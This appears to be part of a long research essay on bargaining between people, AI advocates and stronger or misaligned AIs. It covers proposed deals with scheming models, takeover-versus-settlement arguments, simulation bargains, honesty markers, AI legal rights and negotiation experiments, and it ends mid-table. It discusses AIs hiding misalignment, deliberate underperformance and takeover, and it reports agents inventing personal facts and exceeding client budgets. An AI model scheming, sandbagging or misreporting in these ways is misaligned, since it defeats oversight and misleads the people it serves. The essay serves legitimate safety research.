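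Early schemers are still weaker than the humans and institutions around them, unlike the rivals that most of the proposed advocates would face. In Redwood's plan, the company would negotiate for itself, with no AI advocate for humanity. The AI would get a representative instead, because it cannot sign contracts, and the foundation's trustees would have a duty to act in its interests.

Redwood also acknowledges practical difficulties. A model might accept a deal in one conversation and fail to act on it in others, so the company would train it on documents that describe the agreement. A model that was never scheming might say that it was, which is a reason to pay only for help people can confirm. Negotiating is also riskier for the AI than for the company, because the AI may reveal its misalignment and then forget the conversation, while the company remembers it. Redwood describes the plan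 as just an idea and suggests testing it on current models that researchers have deliberately trained to underperform.

### Whether a stronger AI would settle or fight

People disagree about what a misaligned AI would do if it became strong enough to defeat humanity before any such deal was made. Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, thinks it would probably still prefer a settlement. He estimates about a 5% chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction, assuming that transformative AI arrives this century.

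A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* argues that many social scientists, perhaps a majority, think war is usually riskier and more wasteful than trade for rational, well-informed parties that can negotiate. It adds that different values do not change this, since simple economic models already assume that people have entirely different aims, and those people usually trade.

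Barnett adds that a takeover could fail, and that someone might expose it while the AI was still recruiting allies. A very capable AI could get rich lawfully instead. It would also have a selfish reason to respect property, because it will want the law to protect what it owns once newer AIs surpass it. He compares humans in such a world to pensioners, who keep their income and savings although their labor is no longer worth much.

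Even if Barnett is right that the AI would settle, the settlement could be very poor for humans. In the unequal contest, the AI would never concede more than 1.5 of the 100 units. Feeding and housing everyone uses much of the land and materials available today, and an AI that wanted to expand quickly would value those most early on. A share that would be generous once the AI had spread through the solar system might not support the current population during the first years of expansion.

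In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare Earth just because it would give up very little by doing so. Earth blocks about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault does not give $77.18 to everyone who would like it. This is a good answer to people who expect the AI to be generous. It doesn't refute Barnett, whose argument depends on the losses from fighting, but it shows that the case for settlement is weak if humans cannot make the AI lose much in a fight.

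In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies theories of war to AI. He accepts that peace leaves both sides better off in principle, but argues that AIs and humans are especially likely to fail to make peace, partly because they will disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and AIs may interpret the same evidence differently from people.

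The running example shows how easily this could prevent a deal. Each side insists on at least what it expects from fighting. If the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning is more than 2*c* percentage points higher than humans' estimate of it, the two sides' demands add up to more than 100. A deal is still possible with a gap of up to 20 points in the close contest, but only up to 1 point in the unequal one, because fighting costs so little there. An advocate could help by showing the AI that humans are stronger than they look, or by telling humans that their position is worse than they believe.

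Goldstein's other main concern is that the balance of power will change. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of winning this year and will have a 99% chance next year. It offers humans 30 units now, but a year later it could demand a new agreement that leaves them 1 unit. Humans who expect this may prefer to fight immediately, because fighting now is worth 20 units to them. Both sides would be better off if the AI could bind itself to the first agreement, but it may not be able to. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities to slow the shift.

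He also expects the two sides to have trouble agreeing on limits to a war once it starts. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and treat prisoners well because each side has cities and soldiers to protect. An AI may have neither, so these bargains would have no obvious equivalent.

Even sufficiently intelligent AIs might not avoid these failures. Some people expect them to, because someone always could have had the same result without a war. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that this is true only in hindsight, and a strategy can be the best one given what a party knows and still lead to a fight. For example, a party that accepts every low offer will keep getting them, so it may be wise to refuse some, even though an offer will occasionally turn out to be final and refusing it will lead to a fight.

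Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, distinguishes this possibility from a conflict that is disastrous for humans but may do the AIs very little harm. Intelligence would not prevent such a conflict, because the AIs would have no reason to regret it. Goldstein excludes this case by considering only AIs with roughly human-level power. As one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger, he argues, the losses from conflict shrink and the stronger side has no need to negotiate.

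Barnett's point about property has a similar limit, because AIs could respect one another's property and still divide up what belongs to humans. Barnett doubts that AIs would unite against humans, since AIs with different goals would have as many conflicts with each other as with humans. But many states have protected their own citizens' property while seizing land from weaker peoples, and they did not need to unite with one another to do so.

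His case is therefore most convincing if many AIs of similar strength still rely on laws and institutions they share with humans. It is much weaker if a single AI is far more capable than everyone else, and that is the AI an advocate for humanity would most need to influence.

### Payment from other worlds

Someone other than the client might also reward the rival. Rolf Nelson promised to switch off simulated AIs that destroyed their humans. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes rewarding the ones that behave well. A civilization that had solved alignment and spread through space would run many simulations of societies like ours. If a misaligned AI took over a simulated society and spared its people, the civilization would give that AI ten planets in the real universe, while an AI that did not cooperate could expect at most a server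 to run on.

A misaligned AI in our world could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to being in one. By sparing humans, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and loses one planet, Earth, if it is not. It should spare them if 10*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, that is, if *q* is above one in eleven, or about 9%. To qualify for the reward, the AI would have to change its own code so that it never harmed humans, and do so before it became smart enough to see through a simulation. Humans would then stay protected even if it later concluded that its world was real.

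Matolcsi acknowledges that the AI might lose far more than a planet by leaving Earth alone if doing so slowed its expansion. He cites Toby Ord's calculation that about one five-billionth of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. Matolcsi allows for a loss of up to one part in 100 million per year, in case aliens are also expanding, and thinks that enough people would give up one part in ten million of humanity's future resources to make up for it.

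Nate Soares doubts that those offering the deal would have enough resources to make it. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history splits into branches, and humanity may solve alignment in some of them. But Soares thinks that success or failure may already be almost completely settled by the time people build the AI. If a doomed world was 75 lucky coin flips away from success, only about one in 40 billion trillion of its branches would survive, too few to secure even one star for the others through trade. Successful branches that split off much earlier would be more numerous, but they would have many more doomed worlds to rescue. Other AIs might also offer the rival a better deal for the same planet.

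Matolcsi replies that the odds are unlikely to be that extreme, because small accidents can easily change history, and that any civilization similar enough to ours could pay. Soares says that 75 flips was the point where the survivors could no longer afford a star, not his estimate of the actual odds. He agrees that 75 flips 50 years earlier would very likely have been enough to save a doomed world. He still thinks aliens are more likely to pay for us than other versions of humanity are.

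Another commenter objected that a misaligned AI that had won could run its own simulations, in which young AIs gained nothing by being kind. Matolcsi mostly concedes that a perfectly calculating AI would care about the total amount offered, not the number of simulations. He would run many anyway, because a less consistent AI might be impressed by the odds of being in one.

The people who made this bargain would give up more planets in the worlds where humanity succeeds than they would save in the worlds where it fails. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for anyone who only wants to maximize total happiness, but he would make it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. The bargain would not stop an AI from killing a great many people during the takeover if that improved its chances.

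An advocate could contribute little to such a trade beyond evidence that people would keep their side of it. Matolcsi says he wrote mainly to provide this evidence, and he promises to give much of his own share of the future to the scheme. Several readers doubted that such a promise could bind anyone, because the people who made it would be safe by the time it fell due. They might then see no reason to give up ten planets for a world they could never visit.

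## How promises between unequal parties could be made believable

The problem raised by the readers who doubted Matolcsi's promise also affects much simpler deals. One side usually has to act first and trust the other to do its part later, when it may no longer have a reason to. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates this with a buyer and a seller. If the seller delivers and the buyer pays, each ends up with 3. If neither does anything, each has 1. If the buyer takes the goods without paying, the buyer gets 5 and the seller gets 0. If the seller takes the money and keeps the goods, the seller gets 5 and the buyer gets 0. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so they don't trade and both end up with 1.

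If a court can enforce the deal, and damages and legal costs leave each side with a payoff of 2 after a breach, honest trade becomes the best choice for both. But a misaligned AI and the people it bargains with may have no court that can hold either of them to a deal.

According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, whether a deal is feasible depends on what each side gains and how credible each side's offer is. These factors roughly multiply, so the deal fails if any of them is zero. Partial doubt also increases how much the AI would demand. CoCo-Q, the weak schemer, would accept about 1.4% of humanity's future resources if it were sure of receiving them. If it thought there was only a one in five chance that people would keep their promise, it would want at least 7%. Below a one in ten chance, it would want more than people could give without losing from the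 deal.

### Why an AI might not believe people

A developer can retrain or delete an AI after making a deal with it. Salib and Goldstein point out that, under current law, the AI could not enforce a contract and its owner could take whatever it had earned.

The AI may not be able to tell whether an offer is real. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people control much of what an AI remembers and perceives, and that they routinely test AIs in invented situations. An AI that hears "we will pay you if you admit that you are misaligned" could reasonably suspect a test. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, told Transformer that developers have an especially strong incentive to trick their AIs into revealing misalignment (*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*).

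A company might strike a deal with one copy of a model and then ask another copy, which doesn't remember the negotiation, to honor it. The second copy has only the company's word that the first one agreed, and a dishonest company could claim this without having made any deal. It is also unclear whether a promise by one copy binds the others.

Redwood's main remedy is for companies to decide in advance when they will be honest with AIs, and keep to it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns this into rules for an imaginary company. The company would reserve a pair of text markers for statements it guarantees to be true, and would train its models to recognize them. It would strip the markers from anything users type. A compliance officer would review every recorded use of the markers and publish a quarterly report. The company could still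 run most of its deceptive tests, as long as it left the markers out.

The policy also covers some conversations without markers. Researchers who make a model forget the policy, or convince the model that another company built it, are not allowed to make it a false offer of cooperation. This rule prevents some useful experiments, but without it an AI could never be sure that the policy it remembered was the real one. Forethought keeps an exception for models that must withstand any input.

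The weak point is that the company still controls the evidence of its own honesty. Forethought wants the training data to include internal records of how the company has applied the policy, including violations. The company could fake these records, and Forethought can only hope that advanced models will recognize forgeries or consider them unlikely. Cryptography doesn't solve this yet. Redwood knows of no method by which a language model could check a secret key without outside tools, which the company could tamper with.

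Redwood would therefore add a promise to try to compensate an AI that was deceived into helping people at its own expense, once the deception was discovered. The company would save the model and the relevant conversations so that later investigators could work out what it was owed. An AI that believed this promise could accept an offer without being sure the offer was genuine. But Forethought's draft states only an intention to compensate, so the AI couldn't be sure of compensation either.

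Keeping small promises may be more persuasive than announcing policies. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that around ten cents a day might be enough to make a misaligned AI cooperate if it strongly prefers a safe gain to a gamble. The AI would know that the payments cost people little, and it could see a long record of them. That record would be weaker evidence that people would keep a promise of 5% of humanity's future, because they would have far more reason to break it.

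At least one developer has already kept a promise to pay a model. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. The money affected its behavior no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work. The experiment started a record of kept promises but didn't show that payment adds much.

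### Escrow and the right to sue

A company can make its promise more believable by handing the payment to a third party before the AI does its part. In Redwood Research's plan for early schemers, a foundation would hold the money in escrow, where neither side can take it on its own. The company then gains nothing by changing its mind. The AI has to trust the foundation's trustees instead of the company, but they don't profit from its work and can build a reputation for paying.

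A promise backed by escrow can still be broken in two ways. Someone must decide whether the AI kept its side of the deal, and if the trustees rely on the company's account, the company can block the payment. A government could also seize the fund or change the law that protects it, and this risk grows the longer the foundation holds the money.

Goldstein and Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, want to give AIs direct access to the courts. AIs could make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. A company that received a vaccine from an AI and refused to pay would owe damages, and the AI's owner could not confiscate the money. Pan thinks that such rights would make deals more enforceable over time, but that people and AIs can make deals without them.

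Salib and Goldstein think people would be unlikely to honor a right of AIs not to be deleted, because it only transfers something from people to AIs, and the more generous it is, the more people gain by abolishing it. People have more reason to honor AIs' contract rights, because they profit from the trades and would lose that profit by abolishing the rights.

Legislatures could still repeal contract rights. Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as a single player, but a particular company or government might profit from repeal even if humanity as a whole did not. They note that legal change is slow, which helps a little because an AI could at least expect the law to last through a short contract.

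### What an advocate could add

An advocate that cannot bind its clients can pass on their promises but can't make those promises more reliable. If it promises a rival 5% of something its clients own, the clients can refuse to hand it over, dismiss the advocate and hire another. This problem would be worst for an advocate for humanity, whose clients include governments that don't obey one another and people who are not yet born.

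The clients could solve part of this problem by giving the advocate control of what it offers. If the advocate holds a fund or a block of computing time and may release it without asking them again, the rival only has to trust the advocate. The rival might find that easier than trusting people, because it could inspect the advocate's instructions and perhaps the model itself. The clients would lose their veto over whatever the advocate holds, so they should probably keep the amount small.

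An advocate that runs outside the developer's control could also keep a record of the negotiation and confirm the terms to later copies of the rival. This would partly make up for the rival's lack of memory, provided the developer couldn't impersonate the advocate. The advocate could say plainly which promises its clients can keep. It might lose some deals, but a rival that had seen it refuse to overpromise would have more reason to believe it the next time.

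### Trading with a rival that may outgrow its promises

A weaker advocate may be able to test a vaccine, but it can't reliably tell whether a rival whose mind it doesn't understand intends to keep a promise. Even if the rival sincerely means to keep its word this year, it may be strong enough next year to break it with little consequence to itself.

Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and the AI make many small trades, each of which an ordinary court could enforce. A contract not to attack each other would not help, they point out, because if the AI broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear the case and perhaps nobody left to sue.

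Suppose a rival offers ten medicines for ten blocks of computing time. The advocate asks for one medicine, has people test it, hands over one block, and then asks for the next. If the rival stops after six, the clients have given six blocks and received six medicines without having to trust the rival. The rival risks the value of one medicine at a time. It makes sense for the rival to deliver first because a more capable party can usually bear a small loss more easily, and a court can enforce the debt against the clients.

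Without a court, the clients have nothing to lose by refusing to pay for the tenth and last medicine, so the rival won't deliver it. The ninth trade is then effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every earlier trade. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume that nobody knows in advance which trade will be the last.

Salib and Goldstein compare the value of continued trade with the value of an attack. In their example, a side that attacks an unprepared opponent gains 5,000 and ends the relationship, while each trade gains it 3. After 1,667 trades, a side has gained more than it would have from attacking. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation ignores *discounting*, the lower value of gains that come later or may never come. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades.

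That understates the problem. If each trade is worth a fraction *r* less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/*r*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, that limit corresponds to about a 20% chance each year that the relationship will end. If an AI expected its developer to replace it within a year or two, *r* would be well over the limit, and no number of trades would make peace the better choice. Larger gains from each trade would help, and so would a promise not to replace the AI, if the AI believed it.

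Even when trade is worth more than an attack, peace depends on what each side expects the other to do. In the same model, if one side attacks, the other gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade, so a rival that expects an attack should also attack. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs legal rights would help partly by signaling that people intend to trade. An advocate could send similar signals, though a rival would probably pay more attention to what the advocate's clients did.

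Staged exchange limits what the AI can take in one step, but what humans hand over may add up. In the earlier contest over 100 units, each percentage point added to the AI's chance of winning reduces what humans could expect without a deal by one unit. If humans trade computing time that raises that chance by two points for a vaccine worth one unit, they lose more than they gain, even if the vaccine works perfectly. To judge whether a step leaves them better off, humans must count the power they hand over as a loss.

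Payment can also encourage the wrong behavior. Transformer gives the example of an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed. An AI might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it later.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the AI's rights. An AI would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it would have to record how it used its computing power. The penalty for a violation would depend on how much the violation helped the AI move beyond human control, because it might not have hurt anyone yet. These rules would slow the growth of an AI that wanted to keep trading, but they would do little against one that could hide its violations or was already strong enough to ignore the penalties.

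In their view, trade stops protecting people only when an AI can defeat them while losing almost nothing, or when it has nothing to gain from their work. They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach either point, because even one that is better than people at everything may prefer to leave less valuable work to them. But they acknowledge that trade could stop protecting people sooner if the AI ran short of something people need to live, such as energy.

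A rival that wants a deal now but expects to become strong enough to break it later would need to commit itself in advance. It might delegate part of the bargain to a much simpler AI whose instructions the advocate can audit. The advocate would then need to understand only the simpler AI, but it would also need some assurance that the rival could not later switch the simpler AI off.

### When both sides can commit

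The methods that make promises more believable also make threats more believable, so they don't always make conflict less likely. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, that can make fully credible commitments.

In the first phase, each AI decides how it will bargain and eventually commits to a *program*, a procedure that determines what it will demand and what it will do if the talks fail. The program can depend on the other side's program. For example, Alice might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Before settling on a program, an AI can commit to part of one, such as a minimum demand, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor. It can also spend time thinking, or open and close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments.

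In the second phase, each AI knows which program the other has chosen, and the programs output their demands. If the demands are compatible, the AIs divide the resource accordingly. If Alice has committed to demanding 50% and Bob 70%, there is no deal, and each follows its program's instructions for that case, which may be to walk away or fight.

The fairly close contest from the earlier example shows how this can go wrong. The Nash solution gave the rival 70 units and the humans 30, and a fight would leave them with 60 and 20 on average. Suppose the rival can lock in a demand for 79 units and the advocate can lock in a demand for 39.

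| Outcome (rival, humans) | Advocate stays flexible | Advocate locks in 39 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival stays flexible** | 70, 30 | 61, 39 |
| **Rival locks in 79** | 79, 21 | 60, 20 (they fight) |

Each side does best by locking in its demand while the other stays flexible. If the rival commits first and the advocate learns of it, the advocate should accept 21, because fighting is worth only 20. A rival that can commit faster therefore takes most of the surplus. If both commit before either can verify the other's commitment, they fight, although both would have preferred any other result in the table. The advocate could add an exception that lets it back down if the rival has also committed, but a rival that knew of the exception would lock in 79.

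A rival that predicts better has a similar advantage, because it can safely make a high demand when it foresees that the advocate will yield. Letting the rival inspect the advocate makes the advocate's promises believable, but may also show the rival how far the advocate would give way.

The advocate might protect itself by closing its channel to the rival until it has made its own commitment. If the rival knows that its demand can't influence the advocate, it has less reason to commit early. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because the rival may do the same. A fixed minimum that the client sets and the rival can see could also work, because a rival that predicts the advocate well would foresee that it won't accept less. But the rival has to believe that the client won't lower the minimum when a conflict is near.

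DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the AIs predict each other correctly, so in his model even very capable AIs can fight by mistake. He leaves out doubtful promises, private information, reputation and the choices of human developers, all of which an advocate would face. The model is therefore more useful for understanding how commitments conflict than for judging whether an advocate could make one.

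### Making a failed negotiation less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, has a research agenda on it.

Suppose the rival has locked in a demand for 79 and the advocate a demand for 39. Each adds a clause that applies only if the other has the same clause. Under it, if their demands are incompatible, they will simulate the war instead of fighting it, and both will honor the result. The rival still has a 70% chance of winning everything, but neither side loses the 10 units it would lose in a real war. Their expected shares rise from 60 and 20 to 70 and 30. The clause changes nothing if the demands are compatible. The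 two sides never have to agree on a fair division, which is a great advantage when their values differ.

In the very unequal contest, the same clause would raise the humans' expected share from 0.5 to 1, but they would still have a 99% chance of losing everything.

Another version gives an AI a *surrogate goal*, something new that it cares about slightly more than what it wanted before. An advocate could be made to dislike the deletion of a meaningless file slightly more than a blackout in its clients' city. A rival that wanted a concession would then do better to threaten the file. If the advocate refused and the rival carried out the threat, nobody would lose power. This works only if the advocate gives in to threats against the file as often as it would have given in to threats against the city. The method would fail if clients could overrule the advocate, because they don't care about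 the file.

The Center expects advanced AIs to use such improvements by default, but it sees several ways this could fail. One side may demand more once it knows that a failed negotiation will do less damage. In the table, an advocate that locks in 39 gets it if the rival gives way. If the clause encourages the rival to stand firm, the dispute goes to the simulation and the humans can expect only 30. Each side will therefore want proof that the clause hasn't changed the other's demand. A weaker advocate would find it very hard to check such a claim about a rival's reasoning.

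The parties may also prefer different improvements. The rival might insist on a simulation that gives it a 75% chance of winning, while the advocate insists on 70%. Both sides would do better under either version than in a real war, but they could still fail to agree on one.

Early decisions could rule out an improvement before anyone considers it. An AI might lock in an unconditional demand, or its developer might forbid it to change its values without human approval. The Center points out that the second rule would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach any humans.

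A simulated war also needs a simulator that both sides trust, and the more capable side could rig it more easily. Even after an honest simulation, the loser would have to surrender everything without a fight. People who doubted that the simulation was accurate might prefer to risk a real war, and a rival that expected this would have little reason to accept the clause.

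## Experiments in which weaker AI agents negotiate with stronger ones

Most of these ways of making promises believable are only proposals, but researchers have run many thousands of ordinary negotiations between AI agents, often of unequal ability. The agents negotiated prices and contracts for real people or imaginary companies, and none faced a misaligned AI that could take what it wanted without negotiating. Even so, the results are the most direct measurements so far of what a client loses when the other side has the better negotiator.

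### A market among colleagues

In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees in San Francisco for the market in which Celine's agent sold the folding bicycle, and gave each of them a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. For a week, the agents posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack.

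Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants actually exchanged goods for only one all-Opus run, and they didn't learn which run was real until they had answered a survey about all four. In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

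The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most market data. Some participants had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the two models while the person, their belongings and their instructions stayed the same. Opus agents completed about two more deals each than Haiku agents (2.07, *p* = 0.001). Among the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer.

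The average price was only $20.05, so each difference was 12% or 13% of that. An agent in the real run made about five purchases and sales in total. At that rate, having the weaker model would cost a participant around $14 through worse prices, plus whatever they would have gained from the deals their agent never made.

The sale of a lab-grown ruby shows how some of the difference arose. Opus asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The asking prices therefore account for $20 of the $30 difference between the sale prices.

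Anthropic notes that the agents chose whom to trade with, so the price estimates may overstate how much Opus gained by haggling if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Someone selling a ruby benefits either way, but the distinction matters much more for an advocate facing a single powerful AI, because it has no other buyer to find.

Participants showed little sign of noticing the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. An average near the middle can hide unfairness, because deals that favor the buyer may cancel out deals that favor the seller. Participants also ranked their results from the four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a gap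 that could easily be chance. They may still have felt some difference, since a sample of 28 would reveal only a large one.

They could easily miss it because someone who sells a ruby for $35 doesn't learn that another agent would have sold it for $65. Anthropic found out only because it ran the same market four times, whereas a client who negotiates once with one rival has no other result to compare.

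The stakes were low and the participants were volunteers who would see each other at work the next day, so nobody had much reason to cheat. Some agents still made mistakes. One bought its client a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging for its client to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologized for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online. Such an invented detail is harmless among colleagues, but a rival that caught an advocate inventing facts about its client would have good reason to distrust the advocate's other claims.

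### What a better negotiator cannot fix

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the experiment with books, under more controlled conditions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, and so did their agent, which let the researchers measure how well the agent had understood the participant.

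On average, the agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their clients did. With ten books, that is about 27 of the 45 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is still a weak basis for spending someone else's money.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their clients. A more capable model would presumably have negotiated better, but still for books the clients didn't want. In the Habermolt deliberations, too, agents that knew little about the people they represented seemed to substitute the model's own views. For clients with complicated wishes, a longer interview may therefore help more than a better negotiator.

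Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the earlier market, the model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

### Electronics, cars and homes

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, ranging from the old GPT-3.5 to the reasoning model o3. (This is a different team from the one that tested Advisors, Coaches and Delegates in the chip-trading game.) Zhu and Sun's team collected the retail prices of 100 real electronic devices, motor vehicles and homes, and had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale price of each.

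Both agents knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer knew its budget, which ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Every model bargained with every other model and with itself over 50 of the products at five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations, each limited to 30 rounds.

Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weaker agent costs its client by treating DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and comparing 39 cases in which all seven of the following pairings reached a deal.

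| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | +2.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | +2.09% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | +1.10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | −14.13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | −7.62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | −6.94% |

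A weak buyer that overpays by 2% loses a substantial share of the available discount. DeepSeek-R1 got a discount of only about 6% when it bargained with itself, so a buyer that got no discount would have overpaid by only about 6.5%. GPT-3.5 lost about half of the discount that a strong buyer could get.

Weak sellers had more to lose, and the table understates their losses because it shows changes in price rather than profit. For example, if an item retails for $100 and has an invented wholesale cost of $70, the seller makes $23.89 at the baseline discount and $12.65 at GPT-3.5's discount, so a 12% lower price cuts the profit nearly in half.

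The average payment in the baseline pairing was over $1.4 million, so the payment column mostly reflects the home sales. The comparison leaves out every case in which one of the pairings failed to reach a deal, and those may have been the hardest negotiations.

The full set of negotiations suggests that, at least for GPT-3.5, a weak seller's losses came far more from its own weakness than from the buyer's strength. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, it gave nearly the same discount to every buyer, including other weak models. The best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller.

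Larger models generally did better. Zhu and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, against one another and against DeepSeek-R1. The larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and conceded less as sellers.

However, the agent that negotiates the best price does not necessarily serve its client best. o3 was the strongest negotiator on price as both buyer and seller, but as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every budget. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but also lost many sales. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the highest total profits, 13.3 and 12 times as much as GPT-3.5, by combining good prices with a good number of deals. A seller that loses one customer can wait for the next, but an advocate whose client would be ruined without a deal would do better to behave like GPT-4.1 than like o3.

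### Broken limits and endless haggling

Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents never to exceed their budget and seller agents never to accept less than the wholesale cost. The weakest models broke these rules most often, but violations did not consistently decrease as models got stronger.

| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
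| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget less often than any other model, while o3, the best at getting discounts, did so more than seven times as often. A client who chose an advocate by the prices it obtained could therefore get one that sometimes exceeds the client's budget.

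The violations were concentrated at low budgets. Some budgets were below the seller's cost, so no price was acceptable to both sides and the agents should have walked away. At the lowest budget, the Qwen2.5-7B seller accepted a loss in almost 18.5% of cases. Even o4-mini, which never sold below cost at any other budget, sometimes did so at this one.

Large budgets caused a different problem. Sellers often asked buyers early on how much they could spend, and many buyers told them, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The sellers then aimed for that amount even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers agreed without objecting. The DeepSeek models and the newer OpenAI models avoided this. The other models gave the seller the most useful information they had, as did the agents in Liu's benchmark that revealed their clients' limits.

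Agents with more to spend also bargained less. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since an agent with a budget below the retail price can buy only at a discount. But buyers with ample budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. A client could give the advocate a lower limit than the real one. This would probably get better prices, but the advocate might reject a deal the client would have wanted.

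Some negotiations reached the 30-round limit without a deal or a refusal, which Zhu and colleagues call a deadlock. This happened mostly to weaker buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price. The delay wasted only computing time here, but it would do much more harm in a negotiation with an AI that was growing stronger in the meantime.

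### When the better model does not get the better deal

So far, stronger models have mostly obtained better prices. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, show that the relationship between capability and price is more complicated when the models come from different companies. They ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models, three of different capability from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

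In the game, a retailer buys goods from a supplier. Each unit costs the supplier 30 to make, and the retailer sells it for 60. The retailer knows whether to expect demand for about 80 units or about 40, while the supplier considers both equally likely. The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and if they never agree, both get nothing. The quantity they choose affects the total profit they can share, because ordering too much leaves goods unsold and ordering too little leaves customers unserved.

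More capable models created more value. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the flagship models achieved 98.9% of the highest possible joint profit, the middle tier 96.4%, and the lowest tier 91.0%. The lowest tier also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagships. Nearly all of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only models that did not reason before answering. In most of the loss-making contracts, the retailer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn.

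Those failures occurred between equally capable agents. GPT-4o-mini failed because it made arithmetic errors or failed to follow an instruction, not because its opponent outwitted it. GPT-3.5 also gave all buyers equally generous deals. Together, these results suggest that an advocate needs a basic level of competence before its opponent's strength matters.

Liang and Xu then paired OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2, with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit.

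| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
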